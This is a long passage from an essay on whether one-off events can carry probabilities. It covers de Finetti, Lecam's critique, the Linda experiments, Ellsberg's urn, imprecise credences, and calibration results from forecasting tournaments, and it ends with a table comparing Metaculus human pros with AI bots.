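| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% |
| 700 of 1,000 | 70% | 68% |

The surgeons come to agree because they share the judgement of exchangeability, which is how de Finetti explains why frequencies matter. Stark warns that such agreement depends on conditions that can fail in more complicated problems. He also denies that the uniform distribution represents ignorance. Knowing only that θ lies between 0 and 1 is compatible with infinitely many distributions, so choosing one adds information.

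Kolmogorov required a complex of conditions that people can repeat, whereas de Finetti required only that a person treat the order of the cases as irrelevant. The patients may differ in age, weight and temperament, as long as the surgeon has no reason to expect more successes at one point in the series than at another. This is the surgeon's own judgement, and a colleague may reject it. If all three failures came first, the colleague may suspect that the surgeon is improving with practice and put the next patient's chances well above 67 per cent.

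The theorem still relies on unlimited repetition. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and someone draws both. Red then black is as probable as black then red, so the two draws are exchangeable. But two reds have probability 0, so θ² must average 0, which puts all the weight on θ = 0. Two blacks also have probability 0, which puts all the weight on θ = 1. No distribution does both, and the theorem fails because nobody can extend this series to a third draw. It holds for series that a person could imagine continuing without end, so the endless repetition that Kolmogorov required of actual events now only has to be imagined.

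Exchangeability does not help when an event has no comparable cases. A person can still have a degree of belief that it will happen, but other people have no record of successes and failures from which to arrive at the same number.

### Coherent but wrong

Someone who is 99 per cent sure that the Moon is made of cheese and 1 per cent sure that it is not is coherent. The total error of these two credences under the Brier score is about 1.96, far worse than the 0.52 of the incoherent person who had credences of 0.4 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. The accuracy argument proves only that each incoherent person had a better option, and an incoherent person can still be much closer to the truth than a coherent one.

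Ramsey thought this was no more a defect than the fact that a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false. Logic is a test of whether beliefs are consistent with each other, and he thought the laws of probability are the same kind of test for partial beliefs. De Finetti would add that a sensible person uses all the evidence they have, including frequencies. Other Bayesians add rules such as Lewis's Principal Principle, which ties credences to known chances. That rule is of little use for an election unless someone knows the chance, and critics of the belief interpretation doubt that there is one.

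Another objection concerns how the theory measures credences. In a passage of *A Note on Metastatistics* (1977) that Stark quotes at length, the statistician Lecam imagined a shop owner who has to assign weights to all his goods by comparing them in his hands. No one thinks shops should weigh goods this way, even though the comparisons would determine a weight for every item, up to the choice of unit, if they were consistent and enough of the goods could be divided into equal parts. A person's comparisons between events can determine a credence for every event in the same way.

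Small errors in credences also compound in long calculations. Few people can tell by introspection whether they are 98 or 99 per cent certain that a step in a plan will work. If the plan has fifty independent steps, all of which must work, its probability of success is 0.61 when each step is 99 per cent certain and 0.36 when each is 98 per cent certain.

A shopkeeper who doubts his estimate of a weight can check it on a scale, but Lecam complained that Bayesians do not even claim to make statements that an impartial observer could check. Stark adds that people misjudge an object's weight even while holding it, because its shape, density and colour influence them, so he sees little reason to trust an internal scale for opinions.

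Bayesians can reply that for many unique events there is no better method, so it is reasonable to use credences. They can repeat a calculation with slightly different credences to see whether the errors matter. A forecaster who gives probabilities for many events also builds up a record that others can check. These are good reasons to use credences in a decision, and Stark allows that the theory may serve someone deciding how to bet their own money, but they are weaker reasons for other people to accept the result as a measurement.

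Lecam also objected that a credence does not show what information it is based on. He asked for the probability that Eudoxus had bigger feet than Euclid and the probability that a fair coin will land tails. A Bayesian may answer "one half" to both, with no information about the feet and excellent information about the coin. But the difference does appear in the person's other credences. Both surgeons in the table began at 50 per cent, and ten operations moved one to 67 per cent and the other only to 52. Someone certain that a coin is fair would stay at 50 per cent for the next toss, whatever the earlier tosses showed.

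The digit of π is a harder case for Bayesians. It is a 7 in every mathematically possible outcome or in none, so a strictly coherent person must give probability 1 or 0 to its being a 7, though almost everyone would say one tenth. Lecam noted that even de Finetti admitted such credences are fleeting, since working one out may remove the uncertainty it was supposed to express.

### Linda the bank teller

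Psychologists have studied how well people's degrees of belief obey the axioms. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports the most famous experiment, in which 142 undergraduates read about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked the students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second.

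Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second claim cannot be more probable than the first. Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by *representativeness*: people judge how well Linda fits their picture of a feminist bank teller and report that as a probability. People kept making the error despite several attempts to prevent it. When the first option read "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57 per cent of 75 students still rated the narrower claim higher. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the error. Physicians made it in 91 per cent of their rankings of a patient's possible symptoms.

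Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, questioned whether these people had made a mistake. Statisticians who restrict probability to repeated events would not apply its rules to whether one woman is a bank teller. The word "probable" also has several everyday meanings. Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain the word, as used in the Linda problem, to someone who did not know it. Only 7 of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical. Most of the others were words like "possible" or "conceivable".

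The objection about single events is the weaker of the two. In another version of the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman offered 60 students a choice of bets that would pay $10 if they won, and 56 per cent bet that she was a feminist bank teller. A bet that she was a bank teller would win whenever that one did. A student can recognize the poor choice without believing that any probability applies to Linda. Tversky and Kahneman also noted that the conjunction rule holds in most rival theories of uncertainty, including some that give up additivity. Pruss's incoherent bettor follows it too. The Linda problem therefore tests a much weaker requirement than Kolmogorov's axioms.

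The betting version did not use the word "probable" either, so the word's ambiguity cannot explain all the errors. But the error rate fell from 85 to 56 per cent, so the ambiguity may explain some of them. Incentives may also reduce errors. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that significantly fewer people made the error when they had a mild financial incentive, and that the rate fell dramatically when they could discuss the problem, especially in groups of three.

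Gigerenzer had proposed that errors of this kind shrink or vanish when people think about frequencies. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, none gave a larger number for the feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in 1983, when the error rate on a question about a health survey fell from 58 to 25 per cent once the question asked for a number of people. They thought that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the reason was that "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable".

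In these frequency versions each person saw both descriptions. Kahneman and Tversky later gave the two descriptions to different people, and the estimates for feminist bank tellers were again higher. Hertwig suspected that the word "and" misled people. It can include everyone in either group, as in an invitation to "friends and colleagues", so some people may have counted all bank tellers together with all feminists.

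Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), each group of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description. Hertwig proposed the clearer wording "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that it would remove the conjunction effect, while Kahneman predicted that it would not. The first experiment included one unrelated question about people like Linda, the second included none, and the third included five, which the students had to rank together with the main one. The groups averaged 108, 96 and 40 students in the three experiments, respectively.

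| Average estimate out of 100 | One extra question | No extra question | Five extra questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction was correct in the first and third experiments, and Hertwig's in the second. Kahneman concluded that the ambiguity of "and" was not the cause, and that people reason more carefully about a description they see on its own. Hertwig replied that the extra questions had distorted the comparison, mainly by lowering the estimates for bank tellers in the third experiment. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that people can overcome representativeness under some conditions. A parallel story about a man called James, with "artists" and "Republicans" in place of feminists and bank tellers,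 produced no effect in the first experiment.

A replication twenty years later supported Kahneman's position. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the design on 1,032 people, without the extra questions. The average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists" and 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", so the clearer wording did not lower the estimate. The study found no effect for James.

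None of this establishes which credences people should have, and a Bayesian can say that people who break the rules should change their minds. But it gives some support to Lecam. In the 2001 experiments, the average estimate for the same phrase fell from 40.2 to 21.8 when the researchers removed one unrelated question, which is too large a change for a reliable measurement.

### The fire at Milton Keynes

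Courts often have to decide whether a single past event happened. In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes in England, where an electrical engineer called Nulty had been working alone. The local council blamed a cigarette end he had dropped, while his insurer blamed an old cable that someone had left live. The trial judge thought neither cause likely in itself, but considered the cable only a remote possibility and found for the council.

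In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council*, the council's barrister argued on appeal that proof on the balance of probabilities means a probability above 50 per cent, and that a court choosing from a closed list of possible causes should give each a percentage probability. Toulson (2013) rejected this as "intrinsically unsound". He wrote that a future event may have a percentage chance, but nobody can properly say that there is a 25 per cent chance that something has happened: "Either it has or it has not." In his view, a court has to ask whether the case for believing that the event happened is stronger than the case for not believing it. He was satisfied that it was, and the council won the appeal.

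Toulson also denied that there is any legal rule, as the trial judge had written, that a cause becomes the probable one if every other cause is much less likely. He referred to the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm seas for unexplained reasons. The first judge in that case had accepted a collision with a submarine, which he thought extremely improbable, because he had ruled out the main alternative. The House of Lords held that he should have found the owners' case unproved. A Bayesian can agree with Toulson. If a cigarette is ten times as probable as a cable and nothing else is possible, the probability that the cigarette was the cause is 10/11, or 91 per cent, but it is only 36 per cent if unknown causes have a probability of 60 per cent.

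The remark about past events drew sharper criticism. *Understanding Uncertainty's Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)*, by someone who taught Bayesian statistics at Cambridge, argued that bookmakers and everyone else could sensibly give a probability for the sex of an unborn royal baby, even though it was already settled. Lawyers replied in the comments that the judges meant only that once a court finds that an event probably happened, it treats the event as certain and does not reduce the damages to reflect its doubts.

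That practice can lead to error when a case has several steps, as the judge Mostyn pointed out in 2014. Someone had apparently turned off a sick baby's oxygen in hospital. Mostyn supposed, for illustration, a 55 per cent probability that the tap had been off and, if it had, a 60 per cent probability that a student nurse had turned it off by accident. A court that treated the first finding as certain would blame the nurse, but the probability that she did it is 0.6 × 0.55, or only 33 per cent.

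In 2018 the Court of Appeal adopted Toulson's remarks in another case and called the use of percentages "pseudo-mathematical". Leggatt thought it easy to refute the claim that past events have no probability. If someone tosses two coins and hides them, the probability that both landed heads is 25 per cent for anyone who has not looked. Toulson and Lewis were right that chances no longer apply once an event has happened or failed to happen, but Leggatt argued that probability can also measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim.

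He did not mean a judge's personal credence. Two judges can have different credences and both be coherent, but the parties are entitled to a decision that the evidence justifies. He also did not want judges to use percentages, because in most cases nothing measures the strength of evidence that finely. He agreed with Toulson on that practical point.

Leggatt began his lecture by asking the audience about a pedestrian knocked down by a negligently driven blue bus. The only evidence of whose bus it was is that the defendant runs 80 per cent of the blue buses in town. About two-thirds of those who answered thought this was enough to prove the case. The 80 per cent figure would be the same after every such accident, so a court that accepted it as proof would hold this company liable each time, even for accidents caused by its competitors' buses.

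## Must uncertainty about a unique event come down to one number?

Long before Leggatt doubted that judges could put percentages on evidence, the American economist Frank Knight had a similar doubt about business decisions. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and kept "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A gambler can calculate the chance of a six from the symmetry of the die, and an insurer can count how many buildings burn. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to rely on an estimate, because there are too few similar cases to count.

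The difference mattered to Knight because businesses can turn a risk into an ordinary cost. Champagne makers know roughly what share of their bottles will burst, so they add the loss to the price. Businesses cannot do this with uncertainty, which Knight thought was the source of entrepreneurs' profits.

Knight, who is often cited for the view that unique events have no probability, held a more qualified position. He wrote that uniqueness does not matter if someone can calculate a real probability, since the odds work out just as well for a gambler who plays a different game each time. He also thought nothing is absolutely unique. One could count how many factory extensions had succeeded, though he doubted any manufacturer would rely on the result. He held that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to a person facing one isolated case. Someone who knows only that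 an urn contains red and black balls has to bet as if the two colours were equally probable, even if the true ratio is three to one.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. Roulette was not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy was slightly uncertain, and the weather was moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest in twenty years' time, and the social position of wealthy people in 1970. He saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for these.

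Uniqueness cannot be the whole difficulty. Copper has a price every day, yet a trader in 1937 had little reason to think past prices were a guide to the price in 1957. Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and so behave as if they had multiplied each possible gain or loss by its probability. In practice they assume the future will resemble the present and copy what others do, which is why their confidence can collapse suddenly.

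### Ellsberg's urn

Knight expected people who know nothing about the mix in an urn to bet as if the odds were even. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, by the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), described choices in which many people don't bet this way. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets.

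| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", because they knew how many balls would win for the bets they chose. Thirty balls win for "red" and 60 for "black or yellow", but the number that win could be anything from 0 to 60 for "black" and from 30 to 90 for "red or yellow".

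No single probability measure fits both preferences. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so a person who has a probability for each colour should prefer the bet that is more likely to win. Preferring "red" to "black" then means that

P(red) > P(black).

Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means, by finite additivity, that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow).

Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides leaves P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first preference. The contradiction arises whatever the three probabilities are, so guessing a different number of black balls does not remove it.

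The American statistician Leonard Savage had derived credences from a set of axioms about preferences. One axiom requires people comparing two options to ignore any outcome in which both pay the same. If the ball is yellow, "red" and "black" both pay nothing and the other two bets both pay $100, so anyone who prefers "red" to "black" should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". When Ellsberg tried his questions on Savage, Savage broke this rule and stood by his choices. Ellsberg concluded that such behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that nobody can infer even rough probabilities from it.

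### How common is the pattern, and what does it show?

*A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity* (Oechssler and Roomets, 2014) surveys 40 experiments with urns of this kind. The share of people who were *ambiguity averse*, meaning they avoided unknown odds, ranged from 8 to 93 per cent and averaged about 57 per cent. In the experiments that ruled out indifference as an explanation, the average was 51 per cent.

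Because some people may suspect the experimenter of rigging the urn, Oechssler and Roomets had students hammer nails into a board. Rubber balls bounced down through the nails, and where they landed determined the mix of the two unknown colours, so nobody could have known it beforehand. About 40 per cent of the students still avoided the unknown colours, roughly as many as when a person decided the mix. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, however, Chen found that people preferred the ambiguous bet when nobody else knew the odds either.

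Attitudes to ambiguity also depend on the kind of bet. Martin Kocher and colleagues tested more than 500 people and found the usual aversion to ambiguity for gains of moderate probability, but indifference or a liking for it when the bets involved losses or less likely gains. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) reports that only 6.4 per cent of participants were ambiguity averse when researchers asked how strongly they disbelieved each outcome.

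In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed a much richer set of choices, in which each of 154 people divided money among three assets 50 times. Participants knew the probability that one asset would pay, but not how the remaining probability was split between the other two. The better fit for 43 per cent of them was a model in which people give extra weight to the worse or the better of the two uncertain results, while for 45 per cent it was a model with a single probability of 1/3 for each asset.

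So a large minority, and perhaps half, of people do not choose as if they had one number. That alone doesn't make them right, any more than the popularity of the wrong answer about Linda made it right. The American statistician Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that anyone can get rid of the ambiguity by tossing a coin to decide between two unknown colours. If Ellsberg's urn contains b black balls, a person who bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails wins with probability

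½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 30/90,

exactly as with red. An ambiguity-averse person can answer that once the coin has landed, they are holding an ordinary bet on black or yellow and dislike it as much as before.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, designed an experiment that rules out this answer. People could bet on white, which made up 49 of the 100 balls in one urn, or on green or yellow, which filled another urn in unknown proportions. Before seeing two draws from the unknown urn, with each ball put back, they had to commit to a bet for every possible result. A popular plan was to bet on white if the draws showed one ball of each colour, which wins 49 per cent of the time. But green followed by yellow is as probable as yellow followed by green, whatever the mix, so someone who in that case bets on whichever colour came first will win half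 the time.

Eighteen of the 27 participants chose a plan that was worse than another plan for every urn containing both colours. The standard theories of ambiguity aversion rule out such choices, as does using a single probability. The sample was small, but participants avoided the unknown colours about as often as people do in ordinary Ellsberg experiments. If the motive is the same in both settings, the standard theories do not describe it.

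### Sets of probabilities

A person can still defend the choices in Ellsberg's original urn by not reducing their uncertainty to a single number. *Imprecise probability* represents uncertainty by a set of probability measures. An earlier section used such sets to describe frequencies that never converge, but here they describe a person's beliefs. For Ellsberg's urn, the set contains every measure that gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remaining 2/3 − λ.

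An event's *lower probability* is the lowest value that any measure in the set assigns it, and its *upper probability* is the highest. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3, and that of "red or yellow" from 1/3 to 1, while red is exactly 1/3 and "black or yellow" exactly 2/3. Someone who ranks bets by their lower probabilities will choose "red" over "black" (1/3 against 0) and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3), as most of Ellsberg's subjects did. Every measure in the set obeys Kolmogorov's axioms, but the lower probabilities violate additivity, because black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 while "black or yellow" has one of 2/3.

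Peter Walley explained these values in terms of prices. Suppose a person's range for a candidate's victory is 0.2 to 0.8. They will pay up to 20p for a ticket worth £1 if the candidate wins, will sell one for 80p or more, and may do neither at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against them, because every bet they accept has an expected value of zero or more under every measure in the set.

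James Joyce, who developed the accuracy argument, also defended imprecise credences because he thought thin evidence often fails to support an exact opinion. A person who assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rise in the price of copper over twenty years must consider it more probable than any event with a known chance of 0.49 and less probable than any with a known chance of 0.51. Hardly anyone has evidence that settles both comparisons. Joyce compared the set of probability functions that represents an imprecise credence to a committee whose members disagree, where the person believes only what all the members accept. But the ends of a range are also exact, and thin evidence rarely justifies starting the range at 0.2 rather than 0.21.

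Someone who holds a range of probabilities also needs a rule for making decisions. Suppose the person above can choose £10 if the candidate wins, £10 if the candidate loses, or £4 for certain. Each bet has an expected value between £2 and £8.

| Rule | What it permits here |
|---|---|
| Maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Only the £4 |
| Isaac Levi: choose an option that is best under at least one measure in the set | Either bet, but not the £4 |
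| Walley: choose any option, unless another is better under every measure | Any of the three |

Levi, an American philosopher, rules out the £4 because at least one of the bets is worth £5 or more whatever the probability. Walley allows it because neither bet is worth more than £4 at every probability in the range. So people with the same evidence and the same set of probabilities can still disagree about what to do.

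### When learning widens the range

Imprecise credences can behave strangely when evidence arrives. Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin where you cannot see it and looks up the result of the election, which you have not heard. Your credence in heads is 0.5, and your range for the candidate's victory is 0.2 to 0.8. The friend tells you only whether the results "match", meaning heads and a victory or tails and a defeat.

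Take any probability p of victory from your range. If the friend says that they match, then

P(heads | match) = 0.5p / (0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p.

If the friend says they do not, the same calculation gives 1 − p. Either way, your credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. This widening is called *dilation*. The philosopher Roger White used a similar example in 2010 to argue against imprecise credences.

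You know before your friend speaks that either answer will have this effect. If you follow maximin, you will pay 45p now for a ticket worth £1 on heads, but you will refuse to after hearing either answer. You might even pay your friend to keep quiet. Someone with a single credence of 0.6 in victory avoids this problem, because their credence in heads will move to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability and so stays at 0.5 on average.

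Joyce replied that dilation is the correct response. Once you know that the results match, you know that the coin landed heads if and only if the candidate won, so you must give heads and victory the same credence. To keep heads at 0.5, you would have to narrow your opinion about the election to 0.5, but a hidden coin toss is no evidence about an election. The two possible answers also leave you with different beliefs, although the ranges look alike. After "match", news of a victory would prove that the coin landed heads, and after "no match" it would prove tails.

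This is a good defence of the beliefs. It does less for maximin, which still tells people to pay to avoid free information.

### Elga's two bets

The American philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise credences let people turn down a sure gain. He imagined a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and asked how confident you should be that toothpaste will come next. His bets work equally well for the election:

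- Bet A loses $10 if the candidate wins and gains $15 if the candidate loses.
- Bet B gains $15 if the candidate wins and loses $10 if the candidate loses.

A bookmaker offers you bet A and then, immediately after, bet B. Taking both earns $5 whatever happens. If the probability of victory is p, A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars and B has one of 25p − 10 dollars. As p goes from 0.2 to 0.8, each expected value varies between −$5 and $10. Someone who applies maximin to each bet separately will therefore refuse both, and the rules of Levi and Walley also permit this. Someone with a single credence will never refuse both, because A has a positive expected value whenever p is below 0.6 and B does whenever p is above 0.4.

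Defenders of imprecise credences reply that a person who knows both offers are coming should choose a plan for the pair. Taking both is $5 better than refusing both under every probability, so all three rules forbid the plan of refusing both. A person who has refused A must then accept B. Elga finds it odd that an offer that has gone should affect the decision, since someone who has refused A faces exactly the same prospects from B as someone who never heard of A. The defenders can answer that sticking to a plan is worthwhile because choices made one by one can leave a person worse off overall.

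Elga's argument also doesn't determine which number someone should use. A credence of either 0.25 or 0.75 in the candidate's victory would pass his test. The argument gives people a reason to make consistent choices, which they could do by picking any number in their range and using it for every bet. It does not show that their evidence about the candidate supports that number.

### Three coins at 50 per cent

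The American blogger Scott Alexander defends single numbers against the complaint that they hide how little a person knows. Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) asks for the probability of heads in three cases:

- a fair coin
- a coin that you suspect is biased, without knowing which way
- an unidentified process, perhaps a die or a presidential election, whose outcomes someone has sorted into two groups and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails"

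Alexander answers 50 per cent each time. He argues that the number describes the balance between the outcomes and need not also measure how much anyone knows. People already accept this for yes-or-no answers. He would answer "no" both to whether vaccines cause autism and to whether drinking monkey blood does, although many excellent studies support the first answer and nobody has studied the second question. Anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is can ask that separately.

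The three cases lead to different probabilities once there are results to learn from. Suppose the biased coin lands on one side with probability 0.6. For the unidentified process, suppose the trials are exchangeable and you start, like the first surgeon, with a uniform distribution. The table shows the probability of heads on the next trial. The last row uses a model of Walley's in which the probability after k heads in n trials ranges from k/(n + 2) to (k + 2)/(n + 2).

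| Case | No trials yet | After one head | After ten heads in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Biased coin | 50% | 52% | 60% |
| Unidentified process, single number | 50% | 67% | 92% |
| Unidentified process, Walley's range | 0–100% | 33–100% | 83–100% |

These differences matter to anyone who can investigate before deciding. Suppose you will win £10 for correctly predicting the next result. Watching one trial first is worth nothing with the fair coin, 20p with the biased coin and £1.67 with the unidentified process. Someone who knows only the 50 per cent figure cannot work out whether to watch first. A Bayesian has the missing information in other credences, as with Lecam's question about Eudoxus's feet, so Astral Codex Ten is right that 50 per cent can be a correct answer in all three cases.

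Alexander's third case also depends on the labels. If someone assigns them by tossing a coin, "heads" has a probability of 1/2 even when one party is certain to win the election, because that party is equally likely to get either label. The 50 per cent comes only from the labelling. Once you learn that "heads" means a Democratic victory, or a die landing on six, this reason for saying 50 per cent no longer applies.

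Keeping the figure requires the *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Keynes named the principle in 1921 and showed how easily it leads to contradictions. Suppose you know nothing about the colour of a book. If "red" and "not red" are equally probable, red has a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue a probability of 1/2 each, so three mutually exclusive colours have a total probability of 3/2.

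Knight rejected the principle for a different reason. He wrote that people are confident in the number for a coin because they know there is no reason to expect heads, not merely because they know of none. On his view, a fair coin and an unidentified process should be treated differently even before the first trial, although someone forced to bet would treat them alike.

Alexander writes that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 per cent, though he adds that nobody is in this position, since everyone knows that most technologies have not destroyed the world. But a person who knew no more about AI than that, and who divided the future into "AI destroys the world", "AI greatly improves it" and "neither" and treated them as equally likely, would say 33 per cent.

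A range from 0 to 1 avoids this problem because it stays the same however one divides the outcomes. But it is useless as a forecast, and evidence can fail to narrow it. If a set contains every possible distribution over the long-run frequency of heads, some will be so heavily concentrated on low frequencies that observing ten heads barely changes them, so the range never narrows. The range in Walley's model does narrow, but only because he excluded the distributions that respond least to evidence. His model also needs repeated trials. For an event with no comparable cases, the range stays at 0 to 1, and the only way to narrow it is to make a judgement that counts of past cases cannot supply.

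## Can a probability given to a one-off event be tested?

Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton about a 71 per cent chance of winning. She lost, which was only weak evidence against the forecast, because events with a probability of 29 per cent should happen fairly often. Many people nevertheless concluded that the forecast had been wrong. A victory would have been weak evidence for it, because someone who had said 95 per cent could also have claimed success.

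A single outcome cannot refute a forecast of 0.7. But a forecaster may give probabilities to several one-off events, such as an election result, a coup, a court ruling and a peace treaty, and these forecasts can be scored together.

### Calibration and skill

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. Of every 100 events to which the forecaster gives a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 should happen, even if the events have nothing else in common.

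A forecaster can be calibrated and know very little. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which 50 happen. Anna says 50 per cent every time. Ben gives 80 per cent to the 50 events he thinks likely and 20 per cent to the rest. Carla sorts the events as Ben does but gives the two groups 100 per cent and 0 per cent.

| Forecaster | Likely group (40 of 50 happen) | Unlikely group (10 of 50 happen) | Calibrated? | Brier score |
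|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Carla | 100% | 0% | No | 0.20 |

As before, the Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better. Anna is perfectly calibrated and has the worst score of the three, because she cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians call that ability *resolution*, and the Brier score combines it with calibration:

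Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

The uncertainty is the score someone would get by always stating the overall rate, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's rate and the overall rate, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for Ben and Carla and 0 for Anna. Carla's calibration error is the squared distance between the probability she stated and the actual rate in each group, 0.2² = 0.04. Her score is therefore 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20.

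People can also fake calibration. If someone gives 70 per cent to ten events and all ten happen, the forecasts look too low. The forecaster can repair the record by giving 70 per cent to four events they know will not happen, since 10 out of 14 is 71 per cent. The Brier score penalises this, because each of those four forecasts has a squared error of 0.49. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated in the long run by choosing forecasts partly at random, in light of the record so far.

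Brier scores also depend on how easy the questions are. Anyone can get close to the perfect score of 0 by forecasting sunrises. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) points out that forecasting ability has no absolute scale, so one can only compare forecasters with each other and include some groups whose abilities people already roughly know.

### The geopolitical tournaments

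Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to wonder in the 1980s what the word "expert" meant, because highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected some 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave every possible outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend will continue.

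A much larger test began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up a four-year forecasting tournament between five university teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one team, the Good Judgment Project, and recruited thousands of volunteers. The questions had to be precise enough to score, such as whether a named leader would leave office before a given date. Volunteers could revise their forecasts as news came in.

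Tetlock and Mellers treated the tournament as an experiment and randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions. Some received a short training in probability, which encouraged them to start from a reference class, and some worked in teams. After the first year, they put the top 2 per cent of forecasters, whom they called *superforecasters*, into elite teams. Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2014 that training, teamwork and the elite teams each improved both calibration and resolution. Their project produced the best forecasts in the tournament two years in a row.

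Because everyone answered the same questions, easier questions cannot explain the differences between forecasters. Luck could put some people at the top in one year, but if the ranking were pure luck, only about 2 per cent of superforecasters would still have been in the top 2 per cent a year later. In their 2015 book on the project, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner reported that about 70 per cent were. Working in elite teams with better colleagues may explain part of this persistence, but most of it is hard to explain without skill.

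The tournament also produced an answer to the objection that an exact percentage for a political event is false precision. If calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each is rounded to the middle of whichever of k equal ranges it falls in, the expected Brier score rises by 1/(12k²). Three ranges, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely", raise it by about 0.009, and seven ranges by about 0.002. Rounding a calibrated forecast of 23 per cent to 20 adds 0.03², or less than 0.001. These increases are so small that only a very large set of forecasts could reveal them.

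In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and four colleagues, including Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, analysed 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to categories that match common verbal expressions, including the seven that official guidelines recommend to US intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities, short time horizons or the choice of scoring rule. So at least some people can make distinctions about one-off political events that are lost in words like "probably". This is the strongest evidence so far that such probabilities carry information, but it comes from many forecasters and questions taken together, so it cannot show that any particular probability was right.

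### People against machines

The newest comparison of human and AI forecasters appeared on 1 December 2026. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has for two years set teams of its best human forecasters, whom it calls pros, against teams of AI bots. In the round held in early 2026, ten pros and ten bots answered the same 99 questions. The organisers chose the bots by their performance on other questions, hid the pros' forecasts from them, and used the median forecast of each team for yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, the bots' score on it is

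100 × ln(bots' probability / pros' probability),

so a negative score means that the pros were closer. The last column of the table converts each average into a single example.

| Tournament | Bots' average score | If the pros gave 70% to an event that happened, the bots gave |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
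| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

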